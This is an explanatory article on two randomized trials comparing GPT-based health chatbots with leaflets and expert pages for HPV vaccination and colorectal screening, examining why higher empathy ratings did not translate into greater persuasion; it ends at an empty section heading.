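# Why a health message can feel more empathetic or useful without persuading more: chatbots compared with static messages

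## What do ratings of a health message measure, and what counts as persuasion?

Health agencies use leaflets, posters and web pages to persuade people to vaccinate their children, go for cancer screening or give up smoking. These messages are static, meaning that the text does not respond to the reader. In the past few years, researchers have begun to compare them with chatbots, programs built on large language models that reply to each message the user writes. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbots with government leaflets on the vaccine for human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and other cancers. Parents found one of the chatbots more empathetic than the leaflets, but the leaflets were at least as persuasive.

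The two findings come from different kinds of measurement. A parent who gives a conversation four out of five for empathy is judging the message. Persuasion is a change in what the parent believes, intends or does, which the rating does not measure. To estimate that change, researchers randomly assign people to receive different messages and then compare the groups on these outcomes.

### Judging the message

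The simplest ratings are single questions. After reading or chatting, parents in the HPV trial rated how empathetic, useful and relatable the leaflet or conversation was, each from 1 to 5. (The article uses "relevant" in its text but "relatable" in its results table, and the two differ slightly in meaning.) Perceived empathy here means how much understanding the reader felt the message showed. Other health research uses the word differently. *Effectiveness of Narrative Messaging Styles about the Social Determinants of Health*, a Canadian study of stories about the social causes of illness, measures empathy partly by asking how much sympathy readers have for Brian, a fictional character.

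Perceived message effectiveness is a broader judgement, usually measured as the sum or average of several items, and its definition is not settled. *Perceived effectiveness rating scales applied to insomnia help-seeking messages*, a Japanese study, defines it as the subjective likelihood that a message will have a persuasive impact. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* quotes a definition of it as an estimate of how favourably recipients will evaluate the message's persuasive potential. The first definition treats a rating as a prediction of the message's effect, while the second treats it as a prediction of recipients' opinion, which could be very favourable even if the message persuaded no one.

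The rating items also differ in what they are about. Some are about the text. In the Canadian study, people rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with the message overall and how far they found it believable, convincing and strongly argued. Other items are about the rater. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* used a nine-item scale that includes "The message said something that is important to me." *The Development of an Instagram Reel-Based Bystander Intervention Message Among College Students* adapted a University of North Carolina scale on the message's effect on the rater, with items such as whether it "makes me concerned" about the problem. Some items are about other people. *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, a trial of messages on physical activity, used three items. For one, raters judged whether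 inactive people of their age would become more active after reading, and for another, whether the material would help to convince friends and family.

How people rate a message depends partly on whom they have in mind. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008) examined this with 155 students and 100 people from the wider community. Most of them thought of more than one person or group when they judged a message, and the more they thought of, the higher their ratings were. If someone rates a leaflet highly because she is sure it would convince her sister, her rating doesn't show whether it would convince her too.

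Readers cannot tell whether participants in the HPV trial were judging the text, their own reaction or the text's likely effect on others, because the paper does not print the items behind its effectiveness score. The score runs from 4 to 20, which fits four items of 1 to 5 points each. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial by an overlapping team at the University of Pennsylvania. It also gives an effectiveness score with a maximum of 20 and does not print the items. Both papers say the team adapted an existing public health scale, but their citations do not make clear which one. The colorectal paper cites a 2014 presentation by Douglas Opel on talking with vaccine-hesitant parents. The 2025 version of the HPV paper cites the same presentation both for this scale and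 for a different instrument, the PACV-5, which measures parents' general hesitancy about vaccines. The 2026 version instead cites a 2021 paper by Sonawane that, judging by its title, is a study of vaccine safety. The four Canadian statements would also add up to a total between 4 and 20, but nothing in either trial connects them to the Pennsylvania scale.

People do distinguish empathy from effectiveness when they rate a message. In the colorectal trial, readers rated an expert-written patient page as fairly effective (14.8 out of 20) but not very empathetic (about 2.5 out of 5).

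### Measuring a change in the reader

In an invented example of how a trial measures persuasion, researchers randomly assign 100 parents to a leaflet and 100 to a chatbot. Each group is called an arm. Because assignment is random, the arms should be alike on average in everything except the message, including traits the researchers didn't measure. Before and after the message, each parent rates how likely they are to vaccinate their child within 12 months, on a scale from 0 to 100. This rating is the intention score.

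Suppose average intention rises from 30 to 40 in the leaflet arm and from 35 to 50 in the chatbot arm. The chatbot arm finishes 10 points ahead, but it started 5 points ahead, and people who start higher tend to finish higher. If each extra point at the start goes with 0.8 of a point at the end (the Pennsylvania trials found between 0.82 and 0.87), the head start accounts for 4 of the 10 points. The remaining 6 points are the difference adjusted for baseline intention. The chatbot arm had a head start like this in the colorectal trial, where the average starting intention to take a stool test was 34.3, compared with 27.8 in the arm that read the expert page.

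A trial with another 200 parents would have found a difference somewhat above or below 6 points. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that if the trial were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true difference. If the final scores scatter around their predicted values with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance) of 24 points, the interval runs from about −1 to 13. Because this interval includes both zero and 12, the trial has not shown that the chatbot did better or that the two messages are equal. People often miss the second point when they read "no significant difference".

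Cohen's d divides the difference by a standard deviation, so that results on different scales can be compared. Here it is 6/24, or 0.25. The result depends on which standard deviation is used. Both Pennsylvania trials used the one that remained after adjustment. For stool-test intentions in the colorectal trial, this was 21.5 points, so the chatbot's lead of 13.75 points over a neutral text gives a d of 0.64. Dividing by the standard deviation of the starting scores, 32.8 points, would give 0.42. When two trials both use a 0 to 100 scale, comparing the differences in points is safer.

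### Compared with what?

A trial always measures persuasion by comparing one arm with another, so the choice of comparison arm determines what the trial can show. In the HPV trial, parents in the no-message arm went straight to the questions. In the colorectal trial, people in the control arm read a 642-word story about a cat and a dog in a storm, so that they also spent a few minutes reading. Comparing a message with either of these controls shows whether the message has any effect. A health agency that already has a decent leaflet instead needs to know whether it would gain anything by replacing the leaflet with a chatbot.

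Whether a chatbot appears to improve on existing materials can depend on what it is compared with. In the colorectal trial, the chatbot raised people's intention to have a colonoscopy by 4.6 points more than the story did, and the expert page raised it by 5.3 points more than the story did. Someone who saw only the first number would correctly conclude that the chatbot worked, but might buy one without knowing how it compared with the expert page. Neil Sehgal, first author on both trials, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* that it would have been easy to get a positive result by testing a chatbot against nothing or something very weak.

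A second problem with the weak comparison is that people who have just spent three minutes being encouraged to get screened can guess which answer the researchers hope for much more easily than people who have read about a storm. Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider the comparison with the expert page a more credible estimate of what AI-written content adds. In the HPV trial, the team also asked about baseline intentions in a separate survey at least a week earlier, partly to make parents less inclined to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

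Someone who has read nothing about HPV has no message to rate, so ratings have no equivalent of the no-message arm. The colorectal trial's comparison of ratings therefore covers 668 people and leaves out the 247 who read the story. Ratings can rank two messages, but they can't show whether either one persuades more than no message would. A leaflet rated four out of five may have moved its readers by ten points or by none.

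### From rating to behaviour

Trials can look for an effect at several stages between the message and the act. The HPV trial covered four of them.

| Stage | What parents reported | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How empathetic, useful, relatable and effective the leaflet or conversation was | 1 to 5 each; effectiveness 4 to 20 |
| Belief | How important each of 13 reasons for not vaccinating was, such as side effects or the vaccine seeming unnecessary | 0 to 100 |
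| Intention | How likely they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months | 0 to 100 |
| Behaviour | Whether the child had received the vaccine, 15 and 45 days later | Yes or no |

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. In the HPV trial, intentions to vaccinate rose relative to the no-message arm, but reported vaccinations showed no detectable increase. That is weak evidence of no effect, because only 82 of the 1,297 parents had reported a vaccination by day 45, so the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile difference. The follow-up intention scores also mix the last two stages, intention and behavior, because the researchers recorded an intention of 100 for parents whose child had been vaccinated.

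The colorectal paper cites a 2019 study from England by von Wagner and colleagues on how often people who intend to be screened follow through. Among 922 people who intended to have a flexible sigmoidoscopy (a camera examination of the lower bowel) and whose attendance the researchers could verify, 79.9% went. These people already meant to go, whereas someone whose intention rises from 30 to 42 on a 100-point scale after reading a message still says he probably won't. High attendance among people who intend to go also doesn't prove that strengthening other people's intentions would raise attendance, because the two groups may differ in ways that no message changes, such as having free time or a doctor they like.

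Trials that measured vaccination itself have had mixed results. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 88 randomized trials, in which correcting misinformation and providing information had no detectable effect on vaccination rates. But a trial in China by researchers at Fudan University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) did find a difference. LSHTM reports that 7.1% of girls whose parents had used a vaccine chatbot had an HPV vaccination scheduled or received, compared with 1.8% under routine health promotion. This outcome includes some vaccinations that were only scheduled, though booking an appointment is a much bigger step than answering a survey question.

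Converting intention scores into numbers of people requires care because the result depends on how many would have raised their scores anyway. The colorectal trial also tested a single AI-written message, tailored to each reader's age, politics and other details. Among people whose intention score for colonoscopy began at 50 or below, the message multiplied the odds of ending above 50 by about 4.4, compared with the story. If 20% of such people would have ended above 50 anyway, as the paper assumes in an example, the message would move roughly 3,200 more above 50 for every 10,000 who read it. But only about 3% did so in the trial's own control arm, and with that baseline the same odds ratio gives fewer than 1,000. Both figures would still count stated intentions, which the paper says it cannot convert into completed screenings.

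### Why ratings are so widely used

Ratings are easier to collect than evidence of persuasion. *Perceived communication effectiveness in implementation strategies* describes campaign teams using them both to test messages before launch and to monitor how audiences receive them afterwards. One common scale is short enough to add to the end of a questionnaire. A volunteer can rate ten draft posters in one sitting, but the same volunteer can't provide a fair test of whether each poster persuades, because the earlier ones may already have changed their mind. Measuring persuasion takes a comparison arm and many more people, and measuring behaviour also takes weeks of waiting. Recruitment can be hard too. The colorectal team planned for 1,096 adults who had never had screening, but stopped at 984 because it was struggling to find more.

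Ratings are at least as attractive to chatbot developers. Any user can rate a conversation as soon as it ends, and developers don't have to set up a control group. But ratings collected this way don't show that the best-liked version is also the most persuasive. In 2008, *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* observed that campaign researchers were gathering such judgements without knowing much about what they meant.

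## What did parents think of a chatbot and a government leaflet on the HPV vaccine, and which moved them more?

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared chatbots with government leaflets on the HPV vaccine. Between March and May 2025, 1,297 parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada took part. The paper appeared in June 2026 in JAMA Network Open, a peer-reviewed medical journal. A year earlier, the team had posted a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, that analysed 930 of the parents. The two versions agree on most points but differ on one of the ratings and on how well the leaflet's effect lasted.

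### The parents

The team chose the HPV vaccine partly because it prevents about 90% of the cancers that HPV causes, yet the share of American adolescents who have had it has stalled at around 60%. It is also less politically divisive than the COVID-19 vaccines. A full course is two or three doses, so parents don't have to decide again every year.

Sehgal and colleagues recruited parents through two websites that pay people to answer surveys. Parents qualified if they had a child aged 11 to 17 (12 to 17 in the UK) who had not had any doses of the HPV vaccine, or whose vaccination status they did not know. The preprint describes these parents as vaccine-hesitant, but they did not have to be hesitant to take part. One parent told a chatbot that their daughter hadn't been offered the vaccine yet, and that they thought schools took care of it.

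Most of the 930 parents in the preprint leaned against vaccinating. Their average starting intention score was 28 out of 100, and it was lower for sons (24) than for daughters (33). Of the specific reasons on the team's list, parents rated side effects the most important, at 70 out of 100. About 65% of the parents lived in the US and 33% in the UK. Only 27 were Canadian, too few to learn much about parents in Canada.

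### The leaflet and the two chatbots

The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of four arms. Parents in the first arm received no message. Those in the second read 589 to 680 words taken from the web pages of their own country's health agency: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the National Health Service or the Public Health Agency of Canada. They had to stay on the survey page with the text for at least three minutes. The researchers then asked how closely they had read it, and assured them that the answer would not affect their pay. In the preprint, 265 of 271 said they had read it carefully and six said they had skimmed it.

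In the third and fourth arms, parents typed messages to a chatbot for at least three minutes. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, which the team judged to be OpenAI's best for the purpose when the trial began. The team instructed both chatbots to persuade the parent to vaccinate, acknowledge the parent's concerns and correct any mistaken beliefs. It also gave them the reason for hesitating that the parent had rated most important in the earlier survey, so that the first message could mention it.

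The two chatbots' instructions differed by one sentence, which asked the second for conversational replies of no more than three sentences. Sehgal and colleagues call the second the conversational chatbot and the first the default chatbot, although parents had a conversation with both. The default chatbot tended to write long replies with numbered lists. Because the extra sentence changed both tone and length, the trial can't separate the effect of an informal tone from the effect of less text.

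Before the chat began, parents saw an on-screen reminder that "AI is neutral and nonjudgmental", an odd description of a program instructed to persuade them. Reading this may have made parents readier to call the chatbot empathetic. But it can't fully explain the empathy result, because parents in both chatbot arms saw the same screen and only one chatbot scored higher than the leaflet.

### Ratings and intentions side by side

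The table shows how each chatbot compared with the leaflet in the final version of the analysis. A plus sign means the chatbot scored higher. "Not significant" means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

| Measure | Default chatbot compared with leaflet | Conversational chatbot compared with leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 5) | +0.33 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | +0.13 (not significant) | Not significant in the preprint |
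| Relatability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (not significant) | Not significant in the preprint |
| Perceived effectiveness (4 to 20) | −0.38 (not significant) | −1.24 |
| Intention to vaccinate (0 to 100) | −1.35 (not significant) | −5.05 |

Parents rated the default chatbot a third of a point higher than the leaflet for empathy. They also rated it slightly higher for usefulness and relatability, but those differences could be due to chance. Empathy was the only rating on which either chatbot clearly beat the leaflet.

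Parents found the chatbot more empathetic than the leaflet, but it did not persuade them more. After adjusting for parents' initial intentions, those who talked to the default chatbot scored about a point lower on intention to vaccinate than those who read the leaflet, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Parents rated the conversational chatbot about as empathetic as the leaflet, but it raised their intentions to vaccinate by five points less. This was the only clear difference in persuasion between a chatbot and the leaflet, and a health agency choosing between the two by empathy ratings would have missed it.

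Perceived effectiveness matched intention better, with the leaflet first, the default chatbot second and the conversational chatbot third on both measures. But three messages can fall into only six orders, so two unrelated measures would agree one time in six. The gap between the leaflet and the default chatbot could also be chance on both measures. The data do support the conclusion that parents judged the conversational chatbot less effective than the leaflet and that it was less persuasive. Because the comparison is between whole groups, it doesn't show that the individual parents who rated a message highly were the ones who changed their minds.

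### How much did each message move parents?

All three messages raised parents' intentions to vaccinate in the short term. In the preprint, the leaflet raised intentions by 12.3 points more than no message did, the default chatbot by 10.3 and the conversational chatbot by 7.1. The published version reports these effects as Cohen's d values of 0.53 for the leaflet, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one.

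It is less clear whether the default chatbot is as persuasive as the leaflet. The preprint put the chatbot 2.0 points behind, and the standard errors it reports imply a 95% confidence interval from about 7 points worse to 3 points better. That rules out a large advantage for the chatbot, but not a disadvantage that would matter to a health agency, given that the leaflet's whole effect was only 12 points. For the conversational chatbot, the interval runs from about 10 points worse to 1 point worse, so it narrowly excludes zero.

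In the preprint, the default chatbot was 3.2 points ahead of the conversational one on intention, and the reported standard errors imply an interval of roughly −1 to 8. The preprint's statement that the conversational style yielded smaller gains is true of the averages, but the trial doesn't firmly show that one chatbot was more persuasive than the other. The difference in empathy, about 0.4 points, is more striking. Adding one sentence to the instructions was enough to remove the default chatbot's advantage over the leaflet.

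Parents also spent longer with the default chatbot, an average of 307 seconds, which was 70 seconds more than other parents spent with the leaflet. They may have been more engaged, or typing questions and waiting for answers may just take longer. The extra time didn't produce a larger change in intention. Factual errors don't seem to be the reason, since a clinician checked 50 of the chatbots' evidence-based statements and found them all accurate.

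The team measured several other things immediately after the messages:

- **Reasons for not vaccinating.** The leaflet and the default chatbot both lowered the average importance that parents gave to the 13 reasons, and the conversational chatbot did not. All three messages weakened two particular reasons, that nobody had recommended the vaccine and that it wasn't necessary.
- **Other vaccines.** No message clearly changed parents' intentions about flu or COVID-19 vaccines, or their general hesitancy about vaccination.
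- **Small actions.** Parents could give up to half of their survey payment to an immunization charity, and could click a link to book a pharmacy appointment. No message clearly increased either. Hardly anyone clicked the link. Among the 600 American parents in the preprint, nobody in the no-message arm did, and only about 2% did after talking to the default chatbot.

Changes in parents' objections matched changes in their intention to vaccinate more closely than empathy ratings did. The two messages that weakened objections overall also raised intentions most, and one of them was a government web page that readers found less empathetic than the default chatbot.

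### What changed between the preprint and the published paper

Three of the four ratings gave similar results in the preprint and the final version. The default chatbot scored higher than the leaflet on empathy in both. In the preprint, neither chatbot differed reliably from the leaflet on usefulness or relatability, and the final figures for the default chatbot agree. Parents rated both chatbots as less effective than the leaflet in the preprint, but in the final version only the conversational chatbot is clearly lower. The default chatbot's shortfall of 0.38 points is no longer significant.

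In the final results, parents found the default chatbot more empathetic than the leaflet, but their ratings of how effective each was were too close to separate. The preprint had appeared to show that parents also judged the chatbot less effective, as though they could sense that its manner wasn't persuading them.

The two versions include different sets of parents. The preprint left out parents who failed attention checks, parents whom an automated test flagged as possible bots, and 133 parents who gave different first initials for their child in the two surveys. Each exclusion has a sensible reason, but all were made after random assignment, and removing people at that stage can make the arms differ more than they would by chance. In the preprint's sample, 30% of parents in the leaflet arm had a child with at least one COVID-19 vaccination, compared with 18% in the conversational chatbot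 arm. Parents in the leaflet arm may therefore have been more favorable to vaccines to begin with, which could make the leaflet look better.

That imbalance doesn't seem to explain the main result. When the team adjusted for many characteristics, including COVID-19 vaccination, the conversational chatbot was still 5.1 points behind the leaflet. It was 5.0 points behind when the team put the 133 parents back in, and 5.05 points behind in the final version. For the default chatbot, the gap ranges from 1.2 to 2.0 points across the same analyses and is never significant. The intention results are therefore much more robust than the preprint's finding on perceived effectiveness.

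### Fifteen and 45 days later

The researchers asked parents about their intentions again after 15 and 45 days. In the preprint, the leaflet's advantage over no message was 7.1 points at day 15 and 7.4 points at day 45, so a little over half of the immediate effect remained. Neither chatbot had a detectable effect on either day. In the published version, too, only the leaflet differed significantly from no message at day 45.

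In the trial's final analysis, the direct differences in intentions between the leaflet and each chatbot at day 45 were not significant. Penn Engineering nevertheless reports that leaflet readers had higher intentions at day 45 than people who had used the chatbots, and quotes Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior author, as saying the leaflet's effect "actually lasted longer".

These results are compatible. Suppose that at day 45 the leaflet is 7 points ahead of no message and a chatbot is 4 points ahead, and that each estimate could be off by about 5 points either way. The leaflet's effect is then distinguishable from zero and the chatbot's isn't. But the leaflet is only 3 points ahead of the chatbot, which is well within the uncertainty. Researchers have to compare the two effects directly to show that one lasted longer.

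Here, too, the preprint was more favourable to the leaflet. It reported that the leaflet was significantly ahead of the conversational chatbot at day 45, by 5.6 points, among the 671 parents (72% of its sample) who answered the last survey and passed the team's checks. The final analysis weakens this finding. The averages suggest that the leaflet may well have had the more lasting effect, but the evidence is not strong enough to show that it did.

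No message detectably increased reported vaccinations within 45 days, but that is a short time to get a child vaccinated. A parent might need to wait for an appointment. In the UK, where schools give most HPV vaccinations on set days, a newly persuaded parent might have had nothing to do except sign a form when it arrived. Alison Buttenheim, a co-author, told Penn Engineering that vaccination is "more than a communication problem". The researchers point to time, money and access to a doctor as obstacles that neither a leaflet nor a conversation removes.

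### The parents who left early

More parents dropped out of the chatbot arms than out of the other two. The preprint's final counts fit this: 245 parents in the no-message arm and 236 in the leaflet arm, but 223 and 226 in the two chatbot arms. (Those counts also reflect the exclusions for failed checks, so they aren't a pure measure of dropout.)

Dropout is a particular problem for ratings because a parent who leaves a conversation early never rates its empathy. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 parents talk to a chatbot, and that 80 of them would rate its empathy 4 out of 5 while the other 20 would rate it 2. The true average is 3.6. If half of the less impressed parents leave early, the average among those who remain is almost 3.8. Dropout alone would raise the chatbot's rating by nearly 0.2 points, which is large compared with the default chatbot's 0.33-point advantage over the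 leaflet.

Whether dropout distorted the ratings in this way depends on why parents left. Some may have disliked being lobbied by a machine. Others may have had technical trouble, since the instructions warned that a reply could take up to 30 seconds and advised parents to refresh the page if nothing appeared. That would distort the ratings less, because parents who gave up on a frozen page wouldn't necessarily have judged the chatbot's manner harshly. Dropout would also have to explain why the default chatbot gained in empathy and the conversational chatbot did not, when parents dropped out of both groups.

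The final analysis uses imputation, which fills each missing answer with plausible values predicted from the person's other answers. The imputation model includes the ratings, but the ratings table doesn't show how many parents it covers, so it is unclear whether it includes imputed ratings or only those from parents who finished. Either way, all the direct information about how the conversations felt comes from parents who stayed long enough to answer.

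This problem affects intention scores less. When a parent leaves, the researchers still have the intention score from the first survey, which is a strong guide for imputing the later one. Parents can't rate the empathy of a conversation before having it, so imputed empathy scores have to be based on much weaker clues, such as how much the parent trusts AI.

### How the authors explain the result

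Sehgal and colleagues had some reason to expect the chatbots to persuade parents more than the leaflet, because earlier research had found that AI conversations could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, and other trials had reported gains from HPV chatbots. They attributed much of the difference from those earlier results to their choice of comparison. Their leaflet was fairly comprehensive and parents had to spend three minutes with it, while earlier trials often compared a chatbot with nothing, or with a short text that people could click past.

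They also mention the trial's timing. In spring 2025 the US government was itself putting out unreliable information about vaccines, which may have made parents harder to persuade. This could explain why effects were small in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why a chatbot did no better than a CDC page, since distrust of the government should have reduced the CDC page's effect more.

The conversational chatbot's poor results surprised the researchers. Previous studies had found that informal language can increase a chatbot's "social presence", the feeling that a real person is on the other end, as well as people's trust and engagement. In this trial, the chatbot with the more informal instructions seemed less empathetic than the one that wrote long, structured replies. The researchers conclude that small changes to make a chatbot more conversational may not increase social presence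 or persuasion, and can even lower perceived empathy. The content and length of the two chatbots' replies probably explain part of the result.

Better instructions may not have helped much, since the preprint cites research suggesting that the exact wording of prompts matters less with more advanced models. But that is slightly at odds with the trial's own ratings, where one extra sentence in the instructions made a visible difference to empathy. The trial tested only two chatbots against three web pages. A better-designed chatbot or a newer model might do better, and a poor leaflet would be easier to beat.

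The three-minute minimum is probably the most important limit on applying the results outside a survey. Neil Sehgal, the first author, asked in the Penn Engineering article whether hesitant parents would choose to spend three minutes on a CDC page, and answered "Maybe, maybe not". If most would leave after 20 seconds, the trial overstates the leaflet's effect in practice. A chatbot might hold their attention for longer, and the preprint suggests that parents who seek one out could be more motivated than people paid to take part, but they would have to seek it out first. The trial measured how each message affected people who had already agreed to spend a few minutes on it, and did not measure how many parents would choose to do so.

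TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* reported that chatbots are "just as effective" as traditional materials and could be a viable answer to vaccine hesitancy. Penn Engineering's account of the same trial stressed that the chatbots added nothing to what agencies already have. TechTarget's reading is reasonable for the default chatbot's immediate effect, though the trial didn't prove that this chatbot was as effective as the leaflet. It is wrong for the conversational chatbot, which did worse than the leaflet.

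The research team sees chatbots as a supplement to existing materials. Lyle Ungar, another member, suggests in the Penn Engineering article that a chatbot might be more useful if it had other functions, and the group hopes to test systems that also book appointments, send reminders and contact clinicians. Such a system would need a different kind of trial, because if vaccinations went up, researchers would have to work out whether the conversation had persuaded anyone or the reminders had helped parents who were already willing.

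## Does the gap appear in other trials of health chatbots?

The Pennsylvania team's other trial, on colorectal cancer screening, also found that a message could feel more empathetic without persuading more, but only on some measures. People found AI-written material more empathetic than a page by medical experts. The AI material also did more to raise their intention to take a stool test, a home kit that checks for blood or abnormal DNA. But it did no more than the expert page to raise their intention to have a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

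The trial included both a chatbot and a static AI-written message. The HPV trial had only leaflets and chatbots, so it couldn't show how much of the extra empathy came from conversation and how much from the way an AI writes.

### An expert page, an AI-written message and a chatbot

The analysis included 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened or weren't sure whether they had. They took part online in May and June 2025. Most thought they were unlikely to get tested in the next year, and the group's average intention scores were 32 for a stool test and 31 for a colonoscopy.

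Sehgal and colleagues assigned 232 participants to the expert page, a 642-word summary for patients from the medical journal JAMA. The summary covers both the harms and benefits of screening, and notes that the official US recommendation does not favour one test over another.

Another 216 people read a message of about the same length written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The team gave the model the JAMA text and the reader's age, gender, education, politics, type of community, self-rated health and time since last seeing a doctor. They told it to write a persuasive pamphlet without false information. One message, for a 48-year-old conservative man, had a section on self-reliance and ended with the statement that his community and loved ones were counting on him. Each reader got a different text, but it was still a static message because the reader's thoughts and questions couldn't change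 it.

The 220 people in the chatbot arm talked to the same model, which had the same personal details and a ten-step guide to motivational interviewing. In this counselling style, the counsellor uses open questions and reflective listening to draw out a person's own reasons for change. For example, if someone says they are worried that a test might hurt, the counsellor restates the worry before offering any information. The other 247 people read the story about the cat and the dog.

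Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on their material. Only the three fixed texts were standardized for length, though the paper describes the interventions in general that way. The chatbot wrote an average of 1,226 words per conversation, nearly twice the length of the pamphlet, and users wrote 88. People spent about six and a half minutes with it, three minutes longer than others spent with the AI-written message.

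The table compares both AI arms with the expert page. A plus sign means that the AI arm scored higher.

| Measure | Chatbot compared with expert page | Single AI message compared with expert page |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (1 to 5) | +0.85 | +0.55 |
| Perceived effectiveness (maximum 20) | +0.33 (not significant) | +0.70 |
| Intention to take a stool test (0 to 100) | +6.2 | +5.3 |
| Intention to have a colonoscopy (0 to 100) | −0.8 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |
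| Comfort discussing screening with a doctor (0 to 100) | +6.8 | +5.6 |

Dropout is much less of a worry here than in the HPV trial. In the chatbot arm, 13 of 233 people left before the final questions. Even if all 13 had given the lowest possible empathy score, the chatbot's average would fall by only about 0.13 points.

The stool-test result is less certain for the single message than for the chatbot. When the team compared only how much each arm's scores had risen, the single message's lead over the expert page shrank to 4.2 points, with a confidence interval that just touches zero. But this comparison favors the expert page, whose readers started lower, because it doesn't adjust for baseline intention.

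### How much did the conversation add?

The single message gained about two-thirds as much in perceived empathy as the chatbot did, even though it didn't respond to readers. Addressing readers directly and mentioning their circumstances was enough to make the text feel considerably more empathetic than the JAMA page. A health agency that wants its materials to seem more understanding may therefore not need a chatbot.

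The conversation did add some empathy. The chatbot scored 0.30 points higher than the single message (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 0.5, calculated from the paper's standard errors). But there was no detectable gain in persuasion. Chatbot users scored 0.9 points higher than readers of the single message on stool-test intentions (interval −3.8 to 5.6) and 1.3 points lower on colonoscopy intentions (−5.1 to 2.5). The pattern was the same in the HPV trial, except that here an AI also wrote the less empathetic message.

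The conversation may still have added something. Sehgal and colleagues ran an equivalence test to see whether the data could rule out any difference large enough to matter, which they set at a fifth of a standard deviation, or 4.3 points for stool tests and 3.4 for colonoscopies. Equivalence required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within those limits. The stool-test interval ran from −3.1 to 4.8, slightly beyond the upper limit, and the colonoscopy interval ran from −4.5 to 1.9, beyond the lower one. For stool tests, the chatbot could be almost 5 points better than the single message, an advantage nearly as large as the single message's lead over the expert page. A bigger trial might have settled the question, but this one stopped recruiting early and the researchers hadn't planned to test equivalence.

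What people were told may also have affected the 0.30-point difference between the two AI arms. The researchers told chatbot users that they would be talking to a "neutral, non-judgmental" AI, but did not tell readers of the other two messages who had written them, so readers of the AI pamphlet may have assumed that a person wrote it. About 28% of the participants trusted AI only slightly or not at all, and some of them might have rated the pamphlet's empathy lower if they had known its source. As in the HPV trial, though, the word "non-judgmental" may have raised the chatbot's rating.

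Another objection is that the chatbot wasn't very good at motivational interviewing. There is reason to expect the technique to work, since the paper cites a 2022 review of 14 randomized trials in which it increased colorectal screening more than usual care did. But when the researchers analysed the conversations with software that labels counselling techniques, they found that, on average, the chatbot taught in 65% of its turns, checked on the user's emotions in 22% and made the user's values explicit in only 4%. A chatbot closer to a skilled counsellor might have persuaded more people.

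Users nevertheless seem to have liked the chatbot's manner. Among people whose intentions had risen and who now thought they would more likely than not get screened, 26 said the chatbot was convincing because of its human-like quality, the most common explanation. For the single message, the most common explanation was motivation and reassurance, which 34 people mentioned. These are people's own accounts of why they changed their minds, and they may be wrong about the cause.

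### Why stool tests and not colonoscopies?

The same people answered both intention questions right after the same message. The choice of comparison, the time spent and the timing of the questions therefore can't explain why the AI arms produced higher intentions than the expert page for one test but not the other. Empathy alone can't explain it either, because each person gave the message only one empathy rating. The explanation has to involve the tests themselves or the information about them in the messages.

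Sehgal and colleagues suggest that AI may be most persuasive when a decision is unfamiliar or easy to act on. Many people know little about stool tests but may already have firm views about the discomfort of a colonoscopy. An exploratory analysis offers some support. Among people who had never discussed screening with a doctor, the chatbot raised stool-test intentions by about 19 points more than the story did, compared with 3 points among people who had. But the single message and the expert page also worked better among people who had never had that discussion, so the pattern doesn't seem specific to AI.

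A simpler explanation is that the AI messages promoted stool tests. The team had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly each single message used 49 persuasive strategies, from 0 (none) to 3 (high). Two of the strategies, emphasizing the ease of stool tests and focusing on non-invasive choices, each averaged about 2. The JAMA page was neutral between the tests and attributed most of the harms of screening to colonoscopy.

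In one of the paper's chatbot conversations, after the chatbot explained how long each test takes, the user replied that they would probably not have a colonoscopy but might take the stool test, and asked how to get a kit. Later, the same person said that screening wasn't that important, "at least for me". People generally need only one kind of test, so someone who settles on the stool test has less reason to plan a colonoscopy. If that is why colonoscopy intentions stayed flat, the result isn't really a failure of persuasion. Stool-test intentions may also have risen more because of which test the AI recommended than because of how empathetic it seemed. Measuring people's intention to get screened by any method would have helped to separate these possibilities.

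The researchers found no sign that the messages moved people by weakening their stated objections. They asked about 13 reasons for putting off screening, and after they corrected for the number of comparisons, no message differed from the story in how important people rated any of those reasons. But in the HPV trial, the two most persuasive messages also weakened parents' objections overall.

### More comfortable talking to a doctor

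Both AI arms left people more comfortable discussing screening with their doctor. Average comfort was 78 out of 100 after the chatbot and 77 after the single AI message, compared with 71 after the expert page and 70 after the story. The expert page raised intentions for both tests but made almost no difference to comfort. An empathetic message may therefore have benefits that intention scores don't measure, such as making an embarrassing subject easier to bring up.

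The evidence for this is weaker than for intentions. The team measured comfort beforehand, but the published comparison doesn't appear to adjust for it. People in the chatbot arm may have started out more comfortable, since 37% had already talked to a doctor about screening, compared with 28% of those who read the expert page. This difference can't explain the single message's gain, because the figure in that arm was also 28%. The trial didn't track whether anyone later raised the subject with a doctor.

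### A larger trial against a leaflet

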